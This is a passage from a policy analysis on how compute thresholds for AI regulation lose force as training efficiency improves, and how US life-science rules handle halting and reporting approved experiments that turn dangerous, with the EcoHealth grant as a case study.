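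An average rate is also a poor guide to a particular project. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between 2022 and early 2025. After allowing for the developer and the release period, they found that models near the top of the range used compute 41 times as efficiently as models near the bottom. That gap equals more than three years of progress at the threefold rate. On a test of hard mathematics the gap was 186-fold, perhaps because some developers had focused on mathematics. A team that focused on computer security might get similarly far ahead of the average, though nobody seems to have measured this.

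At renewal, reviewers would do better to measure the project's own efficiency gain. They could ask the team to train small models with both the approved and the new methods, and compare how much compute each set of methods needs to reach the same error. A large gain would be a good reason to reopen the assessment, but a small one would be weak evidence of safety, because the results of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that such a test can miss improvements that appear only at scale.

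The rate may also change. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI systems taking over more of AI research. Progress could then speed itself up even with a fixed stock of chips, provided that AI systems both learn to do new research tasks and become cheaper to run quickly enough. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading that share as a probability. The largest source of uncertainty was the rate of efficiency progress, for which he uses a baseline of about 2.5-fold a year. That figure mainly concerns the cost of running models, so it isn't directly comparable with those in the table.

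### How the rules keep up

A threshold meant to prevent a particular level of ability has to fall as methods improve. After a year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to about 3.3 × 10^23 at the threefold rate, or to 1.7 × 10^22 at the 60-fold rate. The second figure is close to the 10^22 FLOP below which the draft treaty requires no report. Existing laws use higher thresholds, and changing them takes longer.

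| Rule | Threshold | Who can change it | Time for 2 × 10^23 FLOP to match it at 3-fold a year | At 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | 10^24 FLOP | The treaty's own bodies | 18 months | 5 months |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | European Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | 3.6 years | 11 months |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | State legislature | 5.7 years | 18 months |

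The European Union has the most developed procedure. Article 51 of the AI Act lets the Commission amend the 10^25 figure and lists algorithmic improvements as a reason. As published in 2024, the Act gives the European Parliament and the member states' Council three months to object. Efficiency would improve in that time by a factor of 1.3 at the threefold rate and 2.8 at the 60-fold rate, but deciding that a change is necessary will probably take longer than the formal procedure. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities are equivalent. This power is more useful for a project like the one in the example, as long as somebody has tested the model and told the Commission.

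Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Legislators amended the Act this year, and it will take full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

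The EU has a separate test for companies that modify somebody else's model. They take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that if they cannot know or estimate the original figure and the model poses a systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the threshold is deliberately high so that most fine-tuning creates no new obligations.

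A ratio does not go out of date in quite the same way as a fixed number, since it rises with the compute used to train the original model. But this one is set far above what fine-tuning usually requires. A company could use all 2 × 10^23 FLOP of the worked example to modify gpt-oss-120b, which took about 5 × 10^24 to train, and that would be only 4% of the original compute. By contrast, Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, explains that any further training by the original developer, however small, belongs to the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model. The developer's existing duties therefore continue.

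American state laws set much higher thresholds. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. The state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definition every year from 2027, but these take effect only if the legislature adopts them. New York's RAISE Act, which became law in December 2025 and takes effect in January 2027, uses the same figure. An earlier version, which the legislature passed in June 2025, would also have covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million, addressing one of the main ways of getting under a compute threshold.

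Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their draft treaty's 10^24 limit to be more capable, "potentially much more", by the time any treaty takes effect. But the treaty's thresholds would be quicker to change, because its own technical staff could revise them. A body that could make an emergency change within 30 days would fall behind by only about 9% if efficiency rose threefold a year, and 40% if it rose 60-fold. The treaty's restrictions on research would also slow the fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. Barnett, another of the treaty's co-authors, thinks any government wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably need some restriction of this kind, because published methods are almost impossible to take back.

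Lowering a threshold only helps if somebody can enforce it. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. They conclude that as dangerous abilities need less compute, finding hidden facilities is the first part of enforcement to fail. A run of 2 × 10^23 FLOP takes about 20 weeks on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the draft treaty would leave outside monitored facilities. In the extreme case where somebody could train a dangerous model on one consumer graphics card, Barnett thinks control through compute would probably be infeasible.

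Supervised projects are easier to regulate as efficiency improves, because the overseer already knows where the chips are and has access to the code. It can tighten the conditions on an admitted project long after a general threshold has become unenforceable against people who hide their work.

### Whether to keep using compute at all

Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), argues that hard-coded thresholds are likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She prefers thresholds that move as models change, combined with other measures of risk. The worked example supports her objection, since the project can pass the equivalent of 10^24 FLOP while its official compute count stays the same.

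Her moving threshold would not necessarily help, though. If a regulator set it to catch, say, the largest few per cent of each year's models, it would rise as other companies built bigger ones. A project that stayed at 2 × 10^23 FLOP would look less and less important while its models became more capable, so the regulator would have to rely on the other measures of risk to identify it.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler argue for using training compute as a first filter. Regulators can calculate it before training begins and check it fairly cheaply, which is true of very few other signs of risk. They think regulators should use compute to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and then use other evidence, not compute alone, to decide what precautions a developer must take.

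This works well for the example if the filter is low enough. The draft treaty's 10^22 threshold would bring the project under monitoring from the start, and inspectors could then test what it produced. A filter at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP would let it through, and nothing would prompt anyone to look again. Low filters catch many harmless projects, so they make sense only if the second look takes few resources. The overseer also has to reapply the filter at each renewal, using effective compute, or the project will keep its original risk tier.

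A more relaxed view is that regulators need only follow the frontier. Pilz, Heim and Brown argued in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that the biggest spenders on compute will tend to discover new capabilities first, because they can apply the same improved methods as everyone else to far larger runs. Mertens and colleagues provide some support for this, finding that compute accounted for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. If this continues, a regulator that watches the few largest developers should see most of the dangerous capabilities before smaller projects have them.

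The same data are much less reassuring away from the frontier. Mertens and colleagues tracked the least compute a major developer needed to train a model that could reach a modest score on a general-knowledge test. That minimum fell from about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to 2.5 × 10^21 in roughly two years. The draft treaty would have required approval and monitoring for the earlier run, but not even a report for the later one. With smaller developers included, the reduction was close to 8,000-fold.

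A threshold that rose with the frontier would move in the wrong direction for such projects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. If the threshold rose at that rate while the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, the ratio between them would grow 15-fold every year. Pilz, Heim and Brown advise governments to prepare for dangerous capabilities to spread, and do not claim that watching the leading developers is enough.

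Results from frontier models can still serve as a warning. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP turns out to have a dangerous skill, a project with 2 × 10^23 FLOP and equally good methods has 500 times less compute than that model used. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the project's overseer has more than five years to prepare. If it improves 60-fold a year, the overseer has about 18 months. Distillation from the larger model, or training aimed at that one skill, could shorten either period considerably. An overseer who hears of such a result should therefore review the projects already admitted as low-risk and work out which of them could develop the skill by their next renewal.

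## Life-science rules for halting and reporting an approved experiment

In the United States, responsibility for noticing that an approved experiment has become dangerous has gradually shifted from the funding agency to the scientist running it. The first rules, in 2012, relied mainly on federal officials reviewing their own agencies' grants. Under the July 2026 policy, the lead scientist must keep checking for danger, stop work if they suspect it and, in the most serious case, report it within 24 hours.

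### How the duty moved to the scientist

The 2012 policy covered research that involved any of 15 listed agents and toxins and could be expected to have one of seven effects, such as making a disease harder to treat. Federal agencies had to look for such research among the projects they already funded as well as among new proposals. They then assessed the risks and agreed a plan with the institution for reducing them. If no plan was good enough, they could withdraw funding. Officials could learn of unexpected results from scientists' annual progress reports, but they might then not hear about a result from February until the following winter.

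A second policy, published in 2014, extended oversight to scientists and their institutions. A lead scientist using any of the 15 agents had to refer the project to a review committee at the institution, and return to the committee if the work began to produce one of the seven effects. The institution then had 30 days to tell the funding agency about the committee's review and 90 days to send a draft plan for any research of concern. Both policies used the same short list of agents, so neither required a scientist to tell anyone if a microbe that wasn't on it turned out to be dangerous.

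The 2017 framework had a narrower focus on research expected to make a potential pandemic pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. The government had paused funding for some of this work in 2014. According to Reason (2025), an American magazine, the framework let funding resume if a panel in the health department first weighed the risks and benefits of the riskiest experiments. Officials chose which proposals to send to the panel based on what an experiment could reasonably be expected to create, so the framework did little about unexpected results. For those, NIH relied on the terms of individual grants. In at least one coronavirus project, it used a stop-and-report clause, which requires the scientist to halt and tell the funder if a stated result appears.

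In 2024 the government combined the two policies. Category 1 was dual-use research of concern, now with a much longer list of agents, and Category 2 was research on enhanced pandemic pathogens. NIH instructions required researchers to assess their work against both categories when they proposed it "and continuously throughout the research life cycle". The rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the president ordered their replacement the day before. NIH then withdrew the instructions in its *Implementation Update*, so there is almost no experience of how well they work.

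### The three triggers in the 2026 policy

The United States Government policy of July 2026 replaced all four of these documents. It keeps the idea of continuous assessment and adds a duty to halt. It has three triggers for approved projects that become either dangerous gain-of-function research, which federal money can't support, or "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which the new federal body must review first.

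| What the scientist notices | Projects affected | What the scientist must do | Time limit for reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work may count as potential dangerous gain-of-function research | Those the federal body has not reviewed | Halt, weigh risks and benefits with the institution's committee, inform the funding agency | None stated |
| The work or its context has changed in a way that raises the risk | Those the federal body has reviewed | Halt, then tell the committee, the institution's designated contact and the agency | None stated |
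| The work may count as dangerous gain-of-function research | All | Halt immediately and tell the same three | 24 hours |

The first trigger matters most for projects that were first classified as low-risk, because no federal reviewer has looked at them closely. Once such a project counts as potential dangerous gain-of-function research, it needs the same 90-day federal review as a new proposal, so the laboratory could easily lose three months or more.

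The policy doesn't define "context" for projects that the body has already reviewed, but the word presumably covers events outside the laboratory. If doctors lost the only good drug against a disease, an unchanged experiment on the microbe that causes it would become more dangerous. An AI project can likewise become more dangerous when somebody else publishes a better prompting method.

The 24-hour rule applies to the prohibited class, which includes any research that "achieves" one of the seven outcomes and could seriously damage society. An experiment with a harmless purpose and a tiny chance of going wrong can therefore enter the class on the day it produces such an outcome. The duty begins when the research "may" meet the definition, even if the scientist isn't sure that it does.

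Suppose a team studying a common bacterium finds, in a routine test, that one of its cultures no longer responds to a standard drug. Resistance to treatment is one of the seven outcomes. If several other drugs still work and the bacterium rarely makes anyone ill, serious damage to society seems unlikely, and the team can probably carry on. If the drug was the last reliable one, the team has to stop at once and report within a day. In cases between these two, the team would have to work out which class the result belongs to, because the class determines whether there is a deadline.

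The policy is much vaguer about what happens next. It doesn't specify who can lift a halt, set a deadline for the agency to answer a 24-hour report, or include a procedure for handling what the experiment has already produced. Work in the prohibited class can't receive federal money, so the halt is presumably permanent unless the scientist can redesign the project.

Purely computational research is outside the ban unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government considers "of concern". The policy does apply when a proposal includes plans to make a risky organism designed on a computer. A project that uses AI to design organisms could therefore come under the policy if the team decides to make one in the laboratory, even if the software hasn't changed. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports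 that the White House will convene officials from several agencies to monitor the combination of AI and biology.

### What "non-trivial likelihood" means in the middle of a project

The "non-trivial likelihood" standard depends on what relevant experts would expect, so a scientist's sincere belief that the work is safe doesn't determine whether the work meets it. Experts' expectations can change quickly once results come in.

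For example, say that experts give an experiment a 1% chance of a forbidden outcome, and that everyone agrees this is "highly unlikely". An early warning sign then appears. Experience suggests that the sign shows up in 80% of experiments heading for the outcome and in 5% of the others. By Bayes' rule, the chance of the outcome is now

*0.01 × 0.8 / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 14%*

Most people would call 14% non-trivial, so the project would have crossed the threshold before anything dangerous existed, which is the best time to stop it. These numbers are invented, and real experts would seldom have such tidy ones, but the calculation shows how one result can make an admission assessment out of date.

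The line between the two classes is harder to find. Research with a non-trivial likelihood of an outcome can go to review, while research with a "substantial risk" of it can't receive federal money. The policy gives no number for either phrase and doesn't define "substantial risk". One committee could set the threshold for substantial risk at 5% and another at 30%, and both could reasonably believe they were following the rules.

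The first trigger is also hard to apply because it combines two uncertain judgments. An unreviewed project must halt if it "has the potential to meet" the definition of potential dangerous gain-of-function research, which itself covers work that "could potentially" lead to a forbidden outcome. If each phrase meant a 10% chance, a scientist would have to stop work with about a 1% overall chance of leading to that outcome. Agencies will probably read the rule less literally, but for now scientists have to guess what level of risk requires them to stop.

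### Who checks the scientist

If the federal body has reviewed a project, the institution's committee must check at least once a year that the scientist is following the agreed plan for avoiding the forbidden outcomes and that the plan is still suitable. The committee sends any changes to the funding agency for approval.

The policy doesn't require this annual check for unreviewed projects. Apart from the scientist's own vigilance, the main safeguard for these projects is the federal body's power to audit scientists' written statements that a proposal falls into neither class. It can audit up to a quarter of these statements, but it may choose to audit none. Scientists write the statements before the work starts, so an audit is better at catching a careless or dishonest forecast than an unexpected result in the laboratory.

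The review body is a real change because it takes over a job that, according to Huxiu, funding agencies used to do for their own projects. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, and their expertise must range from microbiology and clinical medicine to cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement. It must report publicly on its recommendations every year. In a public-health emergency, or where national security requires it, officials can ask for a decision within 30 days. Calling the body "independent third-party" overstates its independence, since the funding agencies set it up and government officials sit on it. It can only make recommendations. The agencies control the money, and the policy gives the body no inspectors and no power to stop a project itself.

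Institutions must train their researchers every year and, according to the law firm Butler Snow's *new federal policy prohibits certain gain of function research*, monitor some research that the government doesn't fund. They report risky projects in this category to their main federal funder only once a year, so the government could learn of an unexpected development in one many months after it happened. The policy only encourages companies with no federal money to follow similar procedures. It also says that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the country would need further legislation.

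A scientist or institution that fails "to recognize and report" unanticipated dangerous gain-of-function research can lose current federal funding and be barred from more for up to five years. This applies to a scientist who honestly missed the danger as well as one who hid it. New grants must also make compliance "material" to payment under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover up to three times its losses from people who knowingly obtain money through false statements. The government may also treat a violation by one researcher as a violation by the institution.

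Scientists who report also stand to lose, because the work may then be ineligible for funding. Suppose a laboratory receives $1 million a year in federal money, including $250,000 for a project with two years left. Reporting a dangerous result could cost it $500,000, while hiding the result could cost it about $5 million over a five-year ban if it were caught. On money alone, hiding the result would pay only if the chance of being caught were below about 10%. The penalty is therefore large enough to encourage honesty if detection is reasonably likely, but an audit of old application forms may not make it so.

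### Which deadlines the government met

The policy's deadlines run from 20 July 2026. Agencies had until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance for institutions on how to comply.

NIH appears to have missed the November date. On 24 November, the list of rule changes in Harvard Medical School's *Immediate* still listed the policy as a future change and advised institutions to keep watching for guidance. The list was otherwise up to date, with an NIH notice from 16 November and guidance NIH had issued three days earlier on screening orders for synthetic DNA. Other agencies may have been quicker. They could also dispute the deadline, because the policy's introduction gives departments 180 days to issue guidance, while a later section gives funding agencies 120.

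The October date is harder to check. In July NIH said the government would lift the suspension of potentially dangerous projects, in place since 2025, once both the guidance and the review body existed. Harvard's list still described those projects as paused, but they would remain paused if either the guidance or the body was missing. The government does not seem to have publicly announced the body by late November, though it could exist without an announcement. A delay would not be surprising, since the presidential order of May 2025 set a 120-day deadline for the policy, which took more than 14 months.

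Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to appoint their committees and designated contacts, and agencies have until the same date to write the new terms into grants. Yet NIH already expects institutions to comply, so a scientist with an alarming result might have to report it within 24 hours to a committee and a contact that don't yet exist. Two biosafety specialists, David Gillum of Arizona State University and Rebecca Moritz, have written their own draft of what the guidance should contain, and asked for comments on it in September through the biodefence newsletter Pandora Report (2026).

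### Listing microbes or judging outcomes

The 2026 policy's definition of a biological agent includes any microorganism that can harm people, animals or plants, spoil food, or damage equipment. Coverage no longer depends on whether a microbe is on a list.

This is a clear improvement for projects that change partway through. Experts list microbes they already know are dangerous, so a mild one that becomes dangerous during an experiment probably won't be listed.

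Anyone can check a name against a list of 15, but to apply the new policy, a scientist has to judge how likely an outcome is and how much damage it could do. The damage can be to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment, and it can come from the release of dangerous information as well as from a microbe. One of the policy's examples is a surge in hospital admissions that makes it harder for the health system to function, and reasonable people will disagree about which results could lead to that.

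AI overseers face much the same choice. A compute threshold is as easy to check as the list of microbes. A rule based on capability evaluations would catch more surprises, but people would have the same arguments about how bad a result has to be to trigger it.

NIH director Jay Bhattacharya calls the change a "paradigm shift". In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026) says the government has explicitly banned dangerous gain-of-function research for the first time, with independent assessment and strong enforcement. The United States Government summary says one clear standard now replaces several complex and subjective policies. Supporters can also point to critics, cited by Reason, who say the older rules never restricted the most dangerous experiments.

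The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) supports strict oversight but objects to this policy. ASM (2026) calls the distinction between dangerous and potentially dangerous research ambiguous, and expects the policy's combination of broad definitions and high penalties to result in a ban on large areas of research that the country needs to prepare for outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, argues that the government should fund safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

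Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, believes the policy is meant to discourage all research connected with infectious disease, according to Huxiu. Huxiu also reports that the 2025 suspensions included some antibody research with no direct link to pathogens. The policy exempts the development of essential medical products, but a scientist who is unsure whether a project qualifies may prefer to study something else.

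The government has produced a single standard, but the critics are right that it isn't clear, because it doesn't define "substantial risk". SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) summarises reporting that even some scientists who want tighter regulation think the vague language could make the rules more complicated. Nobody can know whether useful research will suffer until the agencies explain how they will apply the definitions. Good guidance with worked examples could remove much of the problem. It would also help scientists meet the 24-hour rule by making it easier to recognise what they must report.

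### How other biological rules handle a change

American laboratories that handle the most dangerous known pathogens must also follow the select-agent rules, which the 2026 policy leaves in place. These regulations have the force of law and apply no matter who funds the research. A laboratory must register with the government before possessing any of several dozen listed agents and toxins. Federal inspectors can arrive without warning, and the government can suspend or revoke a registration.

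This list-based system can handle one kind of mid-project change. The government excludes some weakened strains of listed microbes, so laboratories can work with them under lighter rules. If any manipulation then restores or increases a strain's ability to cause disease, the strain automatically becomes a select agent again. The scientist doesn't have to estimate the damage to society. This works only for relatives of microbes already on the list.

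NIH's biosafety rules have different triggers, mostly accidents and violations. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, institutions must report significant problems within 30 days. Certain exposures must be reported immediately, including possible exposures in high-containment laboratories. A draft replacement would require reports of any incident in those laboratories and of any escape that could endanger the surrounding community (NIH, 2026). Public comments on the draft closed on 19 October.

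| | 2026 policy | Select-agent rules | Current NIH biosafety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | A result or change that raises the risk | Possession of a listed agent, including a weakened strain that regains its strength; theft, loss or release | Accidents, exposures, illnesses and violations |
| Fastest reporting duty | 24 hours | Immediate, for theft, loss or release | Immediate, for certain exposures |
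| Covers a laboratory with no federal money | No, only encouraged | Yes | No |
| How much judgement the trigger needs | A great deal | Little, if the agent is on the list | Little for a clear exposure, more for a "significant" problem |

An accident is usually obvious, as when somebody drops a flask or falls ill, but a dangerous result can go unnoticed in a table of data until someone understands it. The 2026 policy doesn't make clear whether the 24 hours start when the data arrive or when a scientist understands them.

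## What oversight did when life-science experiments escalated

The best-documented test of a stop-and-report clause comes from a federal grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that studied how animal diseases reach people. The Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH), reconstructed the case in *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023). EcoHealth had agreed to stop and tell the government if a modified virus grew too well. NIH believes that one did, but reached that view only after reading a progress report that arrived nearly two years late.

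### How EcoHealth got its clause

In May 2014 the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds research on infections, approved a five-year EcoHealth project on the risk of bat coronaviruses spreading to people. EcoHealth passed about $600,000 of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which did some of the laboratory work, and EcoHealth was responsible for supervising that work. That October the US government paused funding for gain-of-function projects that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza viruses or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS more harmful to mammals, or better at spreading between them through the air.

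NIAID learned from EcoHealth's own progress report, submitted on 13 May 2016, that the project might fall under the pause. The report described experiments on chimeras, hybrids of different viruses. The Wuhan scientists had already made some of them by then, according to *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an account by the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know. NIAID (2016) wrote to EcoHealth on 28 May that the grant might include research subject to the pause. It gave EcoHealth 15 days to respond and withheld the next round of funding until it did, according to The Intercept's *NIH Officials Worked With EcoHealth Alliance to Evade Restrictions on Coronavirus Experiments* (2021), which draws on notes congressional staff took from the emails.

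EcoHealth answered on 8 June that its hybrids were very unlikely to cause disease, because they differed considerably from the SARS virus and nobody had shown that the parent of the SARS-like hybrids could infect people. It also offered to stop experimenting with any hybrid that grew more than one log (ten times) better than the original viruses, or grew more efficiently in human airway cells, and to tell NIAID and help decide what to do next. On 7 July NIAID agreed that the pause did not apply and adopted a clause based on the growth benchmark, but left out the test on human cells.

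Critics objected to a grantee writing its own conditions. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, compared it to a teacher letting a student set and grade their own homework. NIH rejects this description. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, quotes a spokesperson as saying that similar language with the same benchmark existed before NIH assessed this grant. Both accounts could be true, since EcoHealth may have offered a benchmark that virologists already used. Advice from a grantee is also useful because the grantee knows the experiments better than the agency does.

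A more serious criticism came from Jesse Bloom, a virologist at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center, who asked how EcoHealth could argue that these viruses needed no special regulation when the case for funding the work was that viruses like them might cause a pandemic. The two claims aren't strictly contradictory, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic could justify a study and still count as "highly unlikely". But that chance would also justify more caution than a promise from the people doing the experiments.

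### How the wording changed

HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* of May 2024, which suspended EcoHealth from federal funding, quotes successive versions of the clause. The versions differ in what the scientists had to compare the hybrid with and what they had to do if it grew too well.

| Date | Document | Comparison virus | What EcoHealth had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | EcoHealth's offer | The original viruses | Stop, tell NIAID, help decide what to do next |
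| July 2016 | NIAID's letter, later added to the award | The "parental backbone strain" | Stop all experiments with the viruses and hand over the data |
| May 2017 | Award notice for year four | None, because NIH omitted the clause by mistake | Nothing stated, though HHS says the clause still applied |
| June 2018 | Award notice for year five | "Wild type strains" | Notify NIAID immediately; further work might need review |
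| July 2019 | Five-year renewal | None | Nothing, because the clause was gone |

The 2018 version was in some ways weaker. The text HHS quotes has no explicit order to stop. It also refers to "wild type strains", meaning viruses as they occur in nature, instead of a particular parent virus. A hybrid has more than one natural relative, so a scientist could reasonably ask which one to use.

In July 2018 NIAID also reviewed the project under the new framework for enhanced pandemic pathogens and decided that the framework didn't apply. The department's expert panel therefore never saw the experiments, although NIAID's procedure was for staff to "err on the side of inclusion" when deciding what to refer for further review. The auditors recommended that NIH check whether staff were following it.

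### The report that NIH did not chase

If EcoHealth failed to use the clause, NIH's main fallback was the annual progress report. Year five of the project ended in May 2019, and the report was due 120 days later, at the end of September. Even an on-time report could have reached NIH up to sixteen months after a result.

EcoHealth started the report in NIH's online system in July 2019 but did not submit it until 3 August 2021. HHS rules required NIH to follow up within 30 days of the missed deadline, but the auditors found no evidence that it did so until 23 July 2021, almost 21 months after the 30 days ended.

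NIH was in regular contact with EcoHealth throughout this period. In July 2019 it renewed the grant without the clause, because it judged that the new work, on more distantly related viruses, did not need it. In April 2020, while reviewing allegations that the pandemic virus had come from the Wuhan institute, NIH told EcoHealth to stop paying the institute. Five days later NIH terminated the whole grant "for convenience", which is not a valid ground under federal rules, and did not tell EcoHealth how to appeal. In July it withdrew the termination and suspended the grant.

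NIH also gave EcoHealth two new grants in 2020. NIAID staff thought the work under one of them might become riskier, so they added another stop-and-report clause. They were relying on EcoHealth to report on itself when its progress report from the earlier project was more than eight months overdue.

EcoHealth says it uploaded the missing report in July 2019 but was locked out of NIH's system before it could submit the report. The evidence is against this. HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025), the later decision to bar EcoHealth from federal funding, cites logs showing that EcoHealth used the system on 72 days between July 2019 and July 2021. It also quotes an email from EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, saying the organisation had assumed it no longer needed to file once NIH renewed the grant. Republican staff in the U.S. House of Representatives (2024) concluded that the evidence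 did not support the lockout claim, and Democratic staff found no records to corroborate it.

EcoHealth's argument about NIH's silence is stronger. NIH had renewed the funding, allowed the work to continue and not asked for the report, so EcoHealth's staff concluded that they were in compliance. They still had to file the report, but the mistake is easy to make when an overseer doesn't enforce its own deadlines.

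### What the experiment showed

When NIH finally read the report, it concluded that a hybrid virus had probably exceeded the benchmark in an experiment on mice. The Intercept puts the difference from the parent virus at about 10,000-fold; a 10-fold increase was supposed to stop the work. EcoHealth disputes that this was "enhanced growth".

Its comments to the auditors raise several scientific objections. The scientists had measured viral genetic material, which includes material from dead virus, rather than infectious virus. The hybrid was ahead early in the experiment, but the difference had disappeared by the end. The experiment used few mice, and nobody repeated it. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, told The Intercept that this was "hairsplitting", because the growth of any virus eventually levels off.

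EcoHealth's objections would matter a good deal in a paper claiming that the hybrid was more dangerous, but they are weaker as reasons for not reporting the result. The 2016 clause applied if there was "evidence of" enhanced growth, and an overseer needs early, uncertain evidence to act in time. But the clause didn't say how to measure growth or at what point in an experiment to do so. If NIAID had settled these questions in 2016, there would have been much less to argue about in 2021.

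EcoHealth also says it had already reported the result. According to Daszak, the late report described the same experiment as the previous year's report, which EcoHealth sent to NIH in April 2018 and discussed with staff on a call that July. Nobody at NIH raised a concern. NIH's experts compared the two reports and thought it more likely than not that the experiments were different, though NIH told the auditors it couldn't be certain.

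If EcoHealth is right, NIH looks worse, because it would have had the result for about three and a half years before questioning it, and the experiment would have taken place in the year when NIH accidentally left the clause out of the award notice. EcoHealth would still have failed to stop and hand over the data at the time, as NIAID's 2016 letter had told it to, and an entry in an annual report does not require anyone to make a decision.

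The parties disagree about whether the notice had to be immediate. EcoHealth says that the amended award notice never used the phrase "immediately notify". That is true of the 2016 wording, but the auditors applied the 2018 wording, which does use the phrase. The auditors agreed with NIH that a progress report does not count as immediate notification, but they also found that NIH had never clearly explained how EcoHealth should give notice or how quickly. They recommended that NIH define the term, and NIH promised to do so within 90 days of the audit's publication.

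The auditors did not assess any experiment's results, or NIH's decisions that the work fell outside the funding pause and the later framework, because these scientific questions were beyond their scope and expertise. Their report is therefore strong evidence that NIH supervised the grant badly, but it can't show that the experiment was dangerous. NIH told the auditors it did not believe either experiment was associated with the virus that causes COVID-19. Several scientists told The Intercept that the viruses in the project were too distantly related to it to have started the pandemic.

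### Missing records and late penalties

The original laboratory notebooks might have shown whether there were one or two experiments. NIH asked for them in November 2021, but EcoHealth had no copies. It forwarded the request to Wuhan and got no answer, and a second request in January 2022 also failed. EcoHealth's staff had met the Wuhan scientists in person at least 20 times between 2014 and 2019 without obtaining copies of the notebooks.

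EcoHealth considers the criticism unfair. NIH asked for the notebooks 18 months after ordering EcoHealth to stop paying the Wuhan institute, when political tension between the United States and China had largely ended communication between EcoHealth and the institute. The auditors acknowledged the difficulty but pointed out that EcoHealth had a legal duty to ensure access. The simplest remedy would have been to collect copies of the raw data every year, while the Wuhan scientists were still cooperating and being paid.

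NIH ended the Wuhan institute's part of the grant in August 2022. It told EcoHealth that any revised grant would require a progress report and inspections of its remaining partners every six months. HHS barred the institute from federal funding for ten years in September 2023 and suspended EcoHealth in May 2024. In January 2025 it barred EcoHealth for five years, counted from the suspension, although such bans usually last no more than three. The House Oversight Committee announced in *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak* (2025) that HHS had also barred Daszak for five years.

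By then EcoHealth had dismissed Daszak, rewritten its policies, and offered to accept an independent monitor and give up research on engineered viruses. HHS replied that the changes came too late to be convincing. The ban came more than five years after the disputed experiment. That was too slow to protect anyone from that virus, but the ban may make other grantees more careful.

HHS based the ban largely on EcoHealth's failure to report, its inaccurate explanations and the missing records, so it did not need to prove that the virus was dangerous. This suggests that overseers should make record-keeping a separate condition, since they can enforce it even when experts disagree about a result.

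### Mousepox and bird flu

In 2001 Australian scientists reported that a mousepox virus they had modified unexpectedly killed mice with natural resistance to the disease, as well as many they had vaccinated. They had been trying to control plagues of mice with a virus that would make the animals infertile, a project that appeared to pose little danger to people. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but it is related to smallpox, so the result raised the possibility that someone could make a human virus that defeats a vaccine.

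The scientists had no stop-and-report clause or dual-use policy to follow, so they had to decide largely for themselves what to do. They discussed the danger for a long time and then published, partly to warn others that such a thing was possible. The wider public learned of the result from the press and the journal, well after the experiment had ended.

Two other scientists in Canberra, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, argued in a letter to the same journal that earlier research had made the result predictable. If so, a reviewer with the right expertise might have caught the problem when the project was admitted. But reviewers of a pest-control project would have had little reason to look for it unless somebody had told them to consider what else the method could do.

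In 2004 a committee of the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, discussed the mousepox case and listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved extra review. The seven outcomes in the US government's later policies closely resemble that list.

In the bird flu experiments of 2011, by contrast, the scientists got the result they were looking for. NIH had funded Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin to study whether H5N1 influenza could become transmissible between mammals. The virus rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Both teams produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a stand-in for people.

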